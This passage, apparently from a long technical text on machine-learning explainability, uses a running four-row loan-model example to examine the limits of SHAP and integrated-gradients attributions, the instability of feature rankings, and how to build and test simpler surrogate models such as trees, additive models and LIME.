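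Sufficiency is also hard to establish for a large model, because it concerns every possible input. Marques-Silva and colleagues instead check a sample of inputs, and count a set of features as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.05 on an insurance dataset with 85 features, and 0.0 on MNIST. They conclude that SHAP's rankings mislead in almost all the tests. But this conclusion assumes the new scores are correct, and the comparison can show only that the two rankings differ. On MNIST, the sample had about 2,900 inputs for images of 784 pixels, so it could easily have missed counterexamples.

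Defenders of the usual values can reply that a Shapley value measures only what its value function specifies. The average-output version measures how far each fact moves the expected score. At (1,1), learning about the guarantor first moves that score from 0.75 to 1.25, a change the sufficiency scores don't capture. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept the premise, since they attribute the problem to the value function and not to Shapley's formula. Bilodeau and colleagues list earlier mismatches that fit the same diagnosis: Merrick and Taly showed that conditional values can be large for features the model ignores, and Kumar and colleagues found simple models whose exact values conflict with intuition.

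The reply is sound, because the usual values are a correct answer to a different question, and "flawed" is a strong word for that. But it doesn't help someone who has already read a zero as "this feature had no effect", and software that presents the values as feature importance makes that reading more likely.

### Signs and directions

An existing customer without a guarantor, at (1,0), has an attribution of -0.25 for x2. Getting a guarantor would leave her score at exactly 1, but she might reasonably look for one after concluding from the attribution that not having one lowers her score by 0.25.

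Even in a linear model, you can't tell from the sign of an attribution alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose the output is 2x and the baseline average of x is 5. Someone with x = 3 gets an attribution of 2 × (3 - 5) = -4, yet raising x would raise the output. If the output is -2x instead, the same person gets +4, yet raising x would lower it. The attribution measures how much the feature's current value shifts the output relative to the average, whereas advice about what to change requires the slope. In a linear model, dividing the attribution by the feature's difference from its average gives the slope, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no such correction works in general for more flexible models.

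#### The theorem

Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is a single person who earns 60,000. Two models use only income, and both give the applicant 500 points and the baseline person 450. Completeness requires income's attribution to be +50 in both models. In the first model, the score falls steadily as income rises. In the second, it rises from 490 at 35,000 to 510 at 45,000, then falls to 450 at 60,000. Despite the identical attributions, a raise of 5,000 would lower the applicant's score under the first model and increase it under the second.

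The general construction works the same way. For any behaviour g of feature j within a distance δ of the applicant's value, we can build an additive model whose curve for that feature follows g there. The attribution is g(x_j) minus the curve's average over the baseline. Changing the curve outside that range changes the average but not the behaviour near the applicant, so the attribution can take any value. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the applicant and have the same attributions, or behave identically there and have different ones.

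Now take any rule that uses the attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature near x. The rule may use x and the baseline as well, and it may toss coins. Its *specificity* is the probability that it correctly answers "rises", in the worst case over all models that rise there. Its *sensitivity* is the probability that it correctly answers "falls", in the worst case over all models that fall. The theorem is:

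$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose a rising and a falling model have the same attributions. The rule must then answer "falls" with the same probability p for both, so it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 - p. Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case probabilities, so they can't exceed these values, and their sum is at most 1. A coin flip that ignores the model achieves a sum of exactly 1.

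The same argument covers any other pair of behaviours, such as whether the output responds to the feature or stays flat. It requires a method that satisfies completeness and a weak form of linearity, which means that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution its own curve would get alone. Marginal Shapley values meet both conditions, and so does *integrated gradients*, which averages the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved it.

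The other assumptions are mild. The feature must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values. The baseline must include something outside the neighbourhood, and one training example there is enough. The class of possible models must be rich enough to match the chosen behaviour near x and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can.

The theorem alone doesn't settle how much someone with a trained network should worry, because specificity and sensitivity are worst cases over every model in the class. A rule could be right about almost every network anyone trains and still do no better than a coin flip by this standard. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They consider one-feature models axⁿ - x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and explain the prediction at x = 1. If the average of xⁿ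 over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

For example, let n = 2 and let the baseline spread evenly from -1.5 to 1.5, so that x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a - 1 and the slope is 2a - 1. They have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. The proof requires a baseline on which x averages 0, but the formal statement omits this condition. The example shows that wrong signs can occur even in a simple model that wasn't carefully chosen, but it is little evidence of how common they are in practice.

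#### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on trained networks, using five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and drew 20 test examples. For each feature of each example, they made 20 copies of the input, varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on every copy. From the outputs they determined whether raising the feature raises the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to predict both answers by checking whether each attribution exceeded a threshold, using its absolute value for the sensitivity question, and repeated this for 40 thresholds.

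SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every test. On some of the tabular datasets, three methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input x did much better: the gradient (the slope at x), an average of gradients over slightly altered copies of x, and LIME. On images, every method was close to chance.

The experiment on direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. The threshold rule assumes that raising a feature with a large attribution will help, and this fails even for the straight line above, where the attribution's sign depends on whether x is above or below average. Dividing the attribution by x minus its average might have corrected some of SHAP's predictions. Consistent with this, integrated gradients generally did better when its baseline was the minimum of every feature than when it was the mean. No feature value can lie below its minimum,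 so the attribution's sign then matches the average slope along the path. The experiment does show that the uncorrected rule, which Bilodeau and colleagues found in published work, is a poor guide to what an applicant should change.

#### Asking the model directly

The proposed remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. For the customer at (1,0), one run at (1,1) shows that adding a guarantor won't help.

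With continuous features there is the question of how many runs are enough. Suppose the output cannot change faster than L per unit of any feature, and the analyst wants to detect a response of at least ε within a distance δ. She picks n random points in that range and reports a response if the output moves at any of them. She never raises a false alarm, and for p features varied together, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a real response as

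$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

The paper's example is a watermark of 10 pixels, with L = 1, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. The paper puts the probability of detecting a response at over 90% with roughly 20,000 runs. The paper's formula gives about 88% for 20,000 runs, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

The formula also assumes that the region where the output responds lies well inside the range. If the region is in a corner, a random point is 1,024 times less likely to hit it, and the number of runs needed rises to about 22 million. The number is this large because ten features vary together. For a single feature, the formula requires five runs, or eleven if the response occurs at the edge of the range. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the model, no better way of choosing points prevents the number of runs from growing exponentially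 with the number of features.

Most applicants ask about one or two features they could change, and answering them with direct queries takes little computation. Direct queries are much less practical for an auditor who suspects that some unknown combination of features matters.

### The order of the features

In the four-row model, x2 has the highest attribution at (1,1) but no influence over the output, so the top-ranked feature is not necessarily the most important, even when the values are exact. Ranks are also less stable than attributions, as Hwang and colleagues found by changing only the baseline sample for each model. Retraining the model is another source of change.

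The earlier example of two features that are always equal shows why. The model f = x1 had marginal values of 0.5 and 0. The model f = x2 gives the same output for every input that can occur, but its marginal values are 0 and 0.5. The data give no reason to prefer either model, so which one a bank ends up with may depend on chance in training, and the top feature can change even though every prediction stays the same. The conditional values of the two features are equal in both models.

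*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, preprint, May 2026) reports how often the ranking of correlated features changes when the same kind of model is retrained with a different random seed. The paper ranks features by overall importance, typically the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs. On a breast cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features differed between retrained models 48% of the time. The paper also found instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets it surveyed.

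If one feature leads in a share q of the models, two models disagree about which one leads with probability 2q(1 - q), which cannot exceed 50%. A 60-40 split would produce a rate of 48%, so that rate does not show that the two features are equally important. The preprint describes the 68% as attribution instability in its abstract, but as a change in the most important feature in its introduction. The second claim is much stronger, because two features could keep swapping places near the bottom of a ranking without affecting the top. The weaker description is safer to cite until someone repeats the survey.

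The theorem in the title is less impressive than the data. Caraker and colleagues call a ranking *faithful* if it places one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model, *stable* if it is the same for all models, and *complete* if it orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to a gap. They argue that when equally good models order two features differently, a ranking can have any two of these properties but not all three.

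As defined, however, faithfulness and stability already conflict. If one model ranks income above debt and another ranks debt above income, a single ranking faithful to both must put each above the other, whether or not it ranks any other pair. A ranking that declares a tie is faithful to neither model, so giving up completeness does not resolve the conflict. The remaining claim, that one list can't match two models that disagree, is true but close to obvious.

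In a further theorem in the preprint, Caraker and colleagues claim that any correlation between two features makes such disagreement inevitable. Their proof needs the much stronger assumption that the features are interchangeable, and it relies on a step they describe as informal. If the outcome depends only on x1, and x2 is a noisy copy of x1, a competent training method with enough data will keep ranking x1 first despite the correlation. Caraker and colleagues say that a computer has verified the preprint's proofs in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its stated assumptions, but not whether the assumptions fit real data or whether the definitions justify the slogan.

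It also misreports at least one earlier result, crediting Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. In fact they prove that marginal SHAP satisfies both, as does integrated gradients under some technical conditions, and then show what such methods fail to reveal.

The preprint's practical advice is sounder than its theorems. An analyst can retrain the model, for example 25 times, and for each pair of features divide the average difference in importance by its standard error. If the result is below about 2, the analyst can't tell which feature ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over all the models, and report that using 25 or more brings the rate of reversals below 1%. That rate can't hold for two interchangeable features, because their averages still differ by chance however many models are trained, so the analyst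 may have to report a tie.

A feature ranking averaged over many similar models describes what such models tend to learn from the data, so it suits someone studying the causes of loan defaults or deciding which measurements to collect. A refused applicant needs the attributions from the one model that scored her, even if her features would rank differently in 24 others.

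## Building a simpler model that imitates the original

The bank's auditor needs a surrogate for the loan model that is short enough to read, and this requirement causes most of the difficulty in building one. Engineers often use "surrogate" to mean a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, such as a calculation of airflow, and that stand-in may be just as hard to understand as the simulation (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*).

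### The procedure

The auditor first decides which inputs the surrogate should cover. A narrower range of inputs usually allows a simpler surrogate. In the four-row model, the formula -0.5 + 2x2 is exact for new customers and the constant 1 is exact for existing ones, but no linear formula is exact for both groups.

Next she needs inputs to run through the original model. The bank's past applications are a natural source, but a tree uses them up quickly. If 400 applications spread evenly over 32 branches, each branch has about 12, too few to choose its next test well. Because the original model can score any input, she can also generate thousands of new ones. The risk is that some will be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the surrogate may then waste branches on copying the original model's behaviour there. (It may also fail on inputs unlike those used to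 fit it.)

She then labels every input with the original model's output, ignoring whether the borrower repaid. Scores make better labels than decisions, because an applicant one point below the cut-off and another 200 points below would both be labelled "refused".

After choosing a kind of readable model, the analyst fits it by minimising its disagreement with the original model's predictions. She then prunes branches or terms that barely reduce the disagreement, because a tree with 300 branches might match the original closely and still be too large to help her. How much fidelity to give up for brevity is a judgement that depends on the reader.

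Finally, she measures fidelity on inputs that she didn't use for fitting or pruning. For a score, a common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x) - \bar f)^2}$$

where g is the surrogate and f̄ is the original model's average output on those inputs. A perfect copy gets 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average gets 0. For yes/no decisions, the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. That can mislead when one answer is rare. If the bank refuses 5% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" agrees with its model 95% of the time. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining two proportions: how many of the surrogate's refusals the original model shares, and how many of the original model's refusals the surrogate catches. "Approve everyone" has an F1 score of 0 for refusals.

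### Trees, rules, lines and curves

A decision tree suits a model with interactions, because each test applies only to the cases that reach it. A reader can also follow one applicant's path down the tree. However, a tree can only approximate gradual change in steps. If the score rises in a straight line with income and incomes are evenly spread, a tree that splits income into k equal bands has an R² of 1 - 1/k². Four bands give 0.94 and ten give 0.99, whereas a linear model fits the line exactly with one slope.

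A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones did not. It works well when a few exceptions account for most of the model's behaviour. In a rule set, each rule applies independently of the others. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* that separate rules are more flexible than a tree, whose paths all share their first tests. But imitating a complex model may take many rules, and readers then struggle to draw conclusions from several at once. Their software lets the user decide how faithful each rule must be, how many cases it must cover and how long it may be.

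Sparse linear models give weights to a few features and leave out the rest. They are quick to read but can't represent curved relationships or interactions. Additive models replace each weight with a curve, and the analyst can also add interactions.

The four-row model shows how much the choice matters.

| Model | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | |
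| Linear: 0.5·x1 + 1.0·x2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Three-leaf tree, x2 first | -0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| Three-leaf tree, x1 first | -0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the best least-squares linear surrogate is off by 0.5 on every row. At (1,1), for example, it predicts 1.5 instead of 1. Its weight of 0.5 for x1 averages an effect of +1.5 without a guarantor and -0.5 with one, so it is wrong for both groups. An additive model without interactions does no better, because a curve over a yes/no feature has only two points, which a straight line already fits.

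The tree that splits first on x1 is exact. Its first branch also shows that x1 = 1 alone determines the output, which the usual Shapley values at (1,1) do not show. Most tree-fitting software would not find this tree because it is greedy, meaning that at each step it picks the split that reduces the error most. Splitting on x2 lowers the total squared error from 2.25 to 1.25, while splitting on x1 lowers it only to 2, so a greedy method starts with x2 and needs four leaves to be exact. If it stops at three, its R² is still 0.94, but it predicts 1.25 for everyone with a guarantor. A reader would wrongly conclude that being an existing customer makes no difference to those people.

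### Trees grown from extra queries

TREPAN, the method that Craven and Shavlik used to fit small trees to neural networks, tackles the shortage of data deep in a tree. It first labels the network's training examples with the network's own answers. Then it repeatedly picks a leaf to split, giving priority to the one with the highest value of

reach × (1 - fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network there. A leaf that receives 30% of inputs and is 90% faithful scores 0.03, so it comes before one that receives 5% and is 50% faithful, which scores 0.025.

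Before choosing a test for that leaf, TREPAN generates enough new inputs to have at least 1,000 that satisfy every earlier test on the path, and uses the network to classify them. A test can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which can replace several ordinary tests. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once it has found with high confidence that nearly all the inputs there get the same answer, and it stops growing the tree when the tree reaches its size limit.

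On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 branching points, against 155 for a standard tree trained directly on the data. But those 10 branching points contained 36 conditions in total, so counting only branching points understates the trees' complexity. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately when it generates examples, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data.

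*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) presents a method for generating inputs that follow the data more closely. The method first models the training inputs as a mixture of groups, with a bell curve for each feature within each group. Features vary independently within a group, but differences between groups preserve some of the correlations between features.

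The tree begins as a single leaf. To split a leaf, the method draws n new inputs that would reach it, labels them with the original model and looks for the test that best separates the labels. It measures how mixed the labels are with the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares. An even split between two labels has an impurity of 0.5, a 90-10 split has 0.18 and a pure leaf has 0. The method weights each leaf's impurity by the share of inputs that reach it, makes the split that lowers the total most, and repeats until the tree reaches its size limit or no split lowers it.

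This description of the data makes it easy to draw inputs for a deep leaf. The tests above the leaf only set a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so the method draws from bell curves cut off at those limits. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the whole population and discards inputs that don't reach the leaf. If one input in 10,000 reaches the leaf, collecting 1,000 takes about ten million draws.

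Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree approaches the greedy tree that unlimited queries would produce, but that greedy tree may not match the original model. For the four-row model, a greedy three-leaf tree that minimises squared error stays at an R² of 0.94 however many queries it uses.

#### Diabetes

One test used a random forest to predict which patients are at high risk of diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and this one was trained on 384 features from the records of 404 patients. Across 20 random splits of the data, trees from the new method had higher median fidelity at every size tested than born-again trees or trees from CART, a standard tree-fitting method. The forest predicted the true diagnoses poorly, with an F1 score of only 0.24, so the tree closely imitates a poor predictor.

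The method also beat CART on 12 other problems, mostly by small margins. For a forest that predicts students' grades, the mean squared difference between the tree's predictions and the forest's was 0.40, against 0.64 for CART. For a neural network trained on the same data, it was 4.27, against 5.10 for CART. Even the better tree was a rough copy of the network, since 4.27 is about two-thirds of the network's own error against the true grades, which was 6.60.

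The most useful finding about the diabetes forest concerned patients over 50 with high cholesterol. The tree classed them as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high risk if they had none. A physician suggested that these diagnoses were a sign that the patient had recently seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to reduce the risk. In the data for this group, patients with no previous visit did have a higher risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was in the forest as well as the tree. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features for the whole population would not have revealed the pattern.

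They then tested whether people could read the trees. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about a 31-node tree and five about a shorter rule list, both fitted to the diabetes forest. The students answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02). On the question with the biggest reported gap, about patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly from the tree and 65% from the rule list. To answer it from the list, students had to notice that only the first three rules could apply.

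This is good evidence, but it covers only one tree and one list, with readers who already knew both formats. Yuan and colleagues cite other reading experiments in which tables, structured text and trees each did best at some task. Reading a surrogate correctly helps only if the surrogate matches the original model. In the diabetes study, the tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions that could be checked, and the rule list's matched on three.

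#### Balancing a pole

The other main test used a controller for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. Students read a tree and a rule set of this controller about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a workshop paper by the same three authors, reports a fidelity of 86.8% for their tree and 83.8% for a CART tree, measured as the share of test states on which each tree agreed with the controller.

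The gap was much wider when the trees controlled the cart. The controller earned a reward of 200, the extracted tree 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6. Each push affects which states come next, so a few mistakes at bad moments can probably ruin a whole run, which an average over test states barely reflects.

A smaller, seven-node tree still earned 152.3, and it reduces to one rule: push right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least -0.286 and its angle is at least -0.071. The rule treats left and right differently, although the physics is the same in both directions. Bastani and colleagues traced this to the simulation, in which movement usually starts towards the left. A controller with this bias might do worse from a different start.

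The same workshop paper shows that a feature's absence from a small tree is weak evidence that the original model ignores it. Of ten trees extracted from forests that predict students' grades, seven included gender. For the three forests whose trees omitted it, the average prediction was still between 0.11 and 0.32 points higher for male students than for female students, on a 20-point scale. Other differences between the groups may explain some of that gap, but the omission of gender from the trees does not rule out a small effect.

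### Additive students

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fit a curve for each feature instead of a tree. They call the original network the teacher and the additive model the student. The method runs the teacher on the training inputs and chooses the curves that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(F(x^t) - h_0 - \sum_i h_i(x_i^t)\right)^2$$

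Here F is the teacher's output, T is the number of inputs, h₀ is a constant and hᵢ is the curve for feature i. If the teacher is a classifier, F is its score before conversion to a probability.

Tan and colleagues build the curves in two ways. SAT uses small trees to improve one feature's curve at a time, cycling through the features repeatedly, and averages many such fits. SAS fits splines, smooth curves made of joined pieces, and penalizes unnecessary wiggles. SAT captures sudden jumps better, but its curves are slightly more jagged where data are sparse.

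To check that students describe the teacher, Tan and colleagues added 1 to the number of bicycle rentals in the training data whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. The new student's humidity curve rose by about 1 in that range, as it should.

They also compared their students with curves made from Shapley values. Each curve's height at a given feature value was the average of that feature's SHAP values over the training cases with that value. At a temperature of 10, for example, the height was the average attribution for temperature among the cases with a temperature of 10. They also included partial dependence, which sets a feature to one value in every case and averages the outputs. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared error) between each additive explanation and a two-layer network, so lower is better.

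| Explanation | Bicycle rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| SAS | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Averaged SHAP values | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The students were bound to have an advantage, since they are the only explanations here fitted to minimise this distance. The size of the advantage is more informative. It was negligible for FICO credit and very large for loan scores. On bicycle rentals, all four explanations are poor. The network's own error on the true rentals was 0.38, and the students' distance from the network was more than twice that. Since the curves can take almost any shape, interactions between features are the likely cause of the poor fit.

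These results aren't evidence against using SHAP values for single predictions. When Tan and colleagues added up each case's own attributions, the error against the true outcomes was 0.37 for bicycle rentals and 1.99 for loan scores, about the same as the network's. When they used the averaged curves, the errors were 1.02 and 5.10. The case-by-case attributions did well because completeness ties their sum to the network's prediction.

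#### What happens to the interactions

An additive student captures only the part of an interaction that its curves can represent. Tan and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial function whose features all lie between -1 and 1. One term is x1 × x2. Because x1 averages zero, this term averages zero at every value of x2, so it doesn't affect x2's curve. Another term is |x3| raised to the power 2|x4|. Its average over x3 is 1/(2|x4| + 1), which appears in x4's curve as a sharp peak at zero. A reader could not tell from the peak that its height depends on x3.

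A student's curve is therefore a good source of hypotheses to test on the original model. In the FICO credit data, experts expected the score to fall as the time since an applicant's latest account increased, but the student's curve rose. When Tan and colleagues varied that feature in the network's inputs, the output rose with it in 70% of cases. The curve showed the general direction correctly but would have misled anyone who applied it to the other 30%.

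#### Adding the pairs

Including a term for each pair of features recovers much of what the curves lose. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025) do this in *midr*, a software package for the R language. It fits

$$f(x) \approx f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

by least squares, and requires each pair term to average zero along either of its features, so that effects of one feature alone go into its curve. The package reports the share of the original model's variation that the surrogate misses, which is 1 - R².

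The worked example is a neural network with ten features, trained on 2,000 artificial cases. A surrogate with one curve for each feature and one term for each of the 45 pairs missed 0.12% of the network's variation on the training data and 0.53% on new data. The second figure is still very small, but the increase shows why fidelity should be measured on new data. The example favours the surrogate because the features are independent and the function the network learned has no interactions among three or more features.

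In another experiment, Asashiba and colleagues trained 50 networks on data with two nearly identical features. The networks agreed where there was data but diverged on unrealistic inputs outside it. Partial dependence relies on the outputs at those inputs, and its curves strayed from the true function, while midr's curves stayed close to it in every run.

As the number of features grows, there are soon too many pair terms to read, or even to fit. Sixteen features have 120 pairs, and fitting them to 10,000 cases took between 18 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the algorithm. The 384 features of the diabetes forest would have 73,536 pairs.

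The four-row model has only one pair of features. Its exact decomposition starts from the average of 0.75, then adds 0.25 if x1 = 1 or subtracts 0.25 if x1 = 0. It adds 0.5 if x2 = 1 or subtracts 0.5 if x2 = 0. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 if x1 and x2 are equal or adds 0.5 if they differ. This reproduces all four rows, as the three-leaf tree does. But the tree shows directly that x2 has no effect when x1 = 1, while a reader of the decomposition has to work out that the x2 term and the pair term cancel.

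### LIME's local fit

The local surrogate in LIME is usually a sparse linear model. For a text, Ribeiro and colleagues fit it as follows.

1. List the words in the text, each marked 1 for present.
2. Make N altered copies, each with a random selection of words removed and marked 0.
3. Run the original model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by exp(-D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ, the width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
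5. Choose up to K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero.
6. Refit the weights of those K words by weighted least squares.

The last step minimises the sum of π(z)(f(z) - g(z'))², where z is an altered copy, z' is its list of ones and zeros, and π(z) is its weight. For images, patches replace the words. (KernelSHAP's regression has the same form but different weights.)

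The width can change the conclusion. Suppose the analyst explains (1,1) in the four-row model and uses each row once. The row (1,1) has weight 1, and each changed feature multiplies the weight by a constant factor. If that factor is 1/4, (0,1) and (1,0) each have weight 1/4, and (0,0) has weight 1/16.

| Factor per changed feature | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Prediction at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
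| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | -0.1 | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| 1/9 | -0.3 | 0.2 | 1.02 |

With a factor of 1, this is the linear surrogate for the whole table. As the factor shrinks, the weights approach -0.5 and 0, the true effects of changing each feature from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1. The weight of x1 changes sign when the factor is 1/3. Because the weights in a LIME explanation can depend on its width, a report that omits the width is incomplete.

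Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that the words affecting each prediction were known. They trained small decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify product reviews, with no more than ten words affecting any prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations included over 90% of those words. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. The test shows that LIME finds the right words in such models, but it does not measure whether the sizes or signs of their weights are correct.

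"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also tested whether explanations help people spot a bad model. The experiment used a classifier trained on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, ten trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

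Explaining one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes. To describe a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues choose a handful of inputs whose explanations together cover the most important features with as little repetition as possible. This gives the reader several small surrogates, but the reader has to guess how the model behaves on inputs that fall between the chosen ones.

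LIME cannot explain some behaviour, whatever its settings. If a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro", a list of image patches cannot explain why, because the colour is in all of them. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the input, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting its fidelity on the altered copies.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, describes the method as fairly robust to the randomness of the altered copies of the input, since copies far from the original have little influence on the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats that randomness as one of several sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. An analyst can measure it by repeating the fit with new copies and checking whether the same words get similar weights.

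## Testing whether the simpler model can be trusted

A fidelity score is an average, so it depends on which inputs are tested. The rule "the score is always 1" agrees with the four-row model only for existing customers. At a bank where 95 of every 100 applicants are already customers, the rule would agree with the model 95% of the time but be wrong about every new customer. Fidelity also compares only outputs, which can match even when the two models rely on different features. The surrogate would then mislead a reader about which features matter.

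The bank's auditor can find many of these problems with four checks. She measures the surrogate's fidelity within groups and on inputs unlike those used to fit it, refits it on new samples, and compares the features the two models rely on.

### Fidelity within groups

She should check the surrogate on each group she plans to draw conclusions about, such as first-time applicants. People close to the cut-off need a separate error rate, because a small error in their scores can change the decision. If only 40 people in the test set belong to a group and the surrogate gets two of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from under 1% to about 17%. She can narrow the interval by finding more applications from that group and running the original model on them.

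R² can be misleading within a group where the original model's outputs vary little. The three-leaf tree that splits on x2 first has an R² of 0.94 over the four-row table. In each group of customers, it is exact on one row and off by 0.25 on the other. Its R² is 0.97 for new customers, but for existing customers the original model's output never varies, so calculating R² would require dividing by zero. Reporting the typical error in points alongside R² avoids this problem.

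An analyst can look for unexpected groups of inputs where the surrogate does poorly by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the size of the surrogate's errors. She should confirm any branch with large errors on new inputs, because a search through many groups will find some that look bad by chance.

### Inputs unlike those used for fitting

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² against the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear at the bottom. That may be true, but R² would also be lower if the network were linear there with a different slope, or if its outputs varied less.

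In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did, but in the middle range it did clearly worse, even though its fidelity was nearly the same in both ranges. Fidelity and accuracy also differed in a second test, on medical insurance costs. The surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network but only 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear model fitted directly to the costs reached 0.78. Anyone who wants to know what drives medical costs should fit a model to the costs rather than to a network's predictions of them.

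#### Simplified transformers

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested simplified versions of small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of symbols, and its *attention heads* control how much each earlier position contributes to the current one. A head computes a list of numbers called the query for the current position and another called the key for each earlier position. The positions whose keys best match the query contribute most.

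Friedman and colleagues simplified this matching in three ways. *Singular value decomposition* (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, so that the analyst can discard the rest. *Clustering* replaces each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. *One-hot attention* gives all the weight to the best-matching position. SVD and clustering used a sample of 1,000 training sequences, while one-hot attention needs no data. Unlike the auditor's tree, these simplified models, or proxies, keep most of the original network, but they too must be tested on whether they make the original's predictions on new kinds of input.

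One task was to predict closing brackets in sequences such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Some test sequences had the same pattern of opening and closing brackets as a training sequence, but with different bracket types. On these, a proxy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly all the same predictions as the original. On patterns not seen in training, the original was still almost perfect, but the proxy often made different predictions.

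On sentences with deeper nesting, the original model predicted about 75% of the brackets correctly. An SVD proxy with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The one-hot proxy, which had matched the original closely on new patterns, was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only the SVD proxy would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles deep nesting, while studying only the one-hot proxy would have led them to overestimate it.

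In another task, transformers trained on Java functions predicted the next character of code. SVD proxies agreed with the original models less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was small for white space and Java's reserved words, but larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function. For these repeated words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. That head appears to help the network copy earlier words. An average over all characters and heads would have hidden most of this failure.

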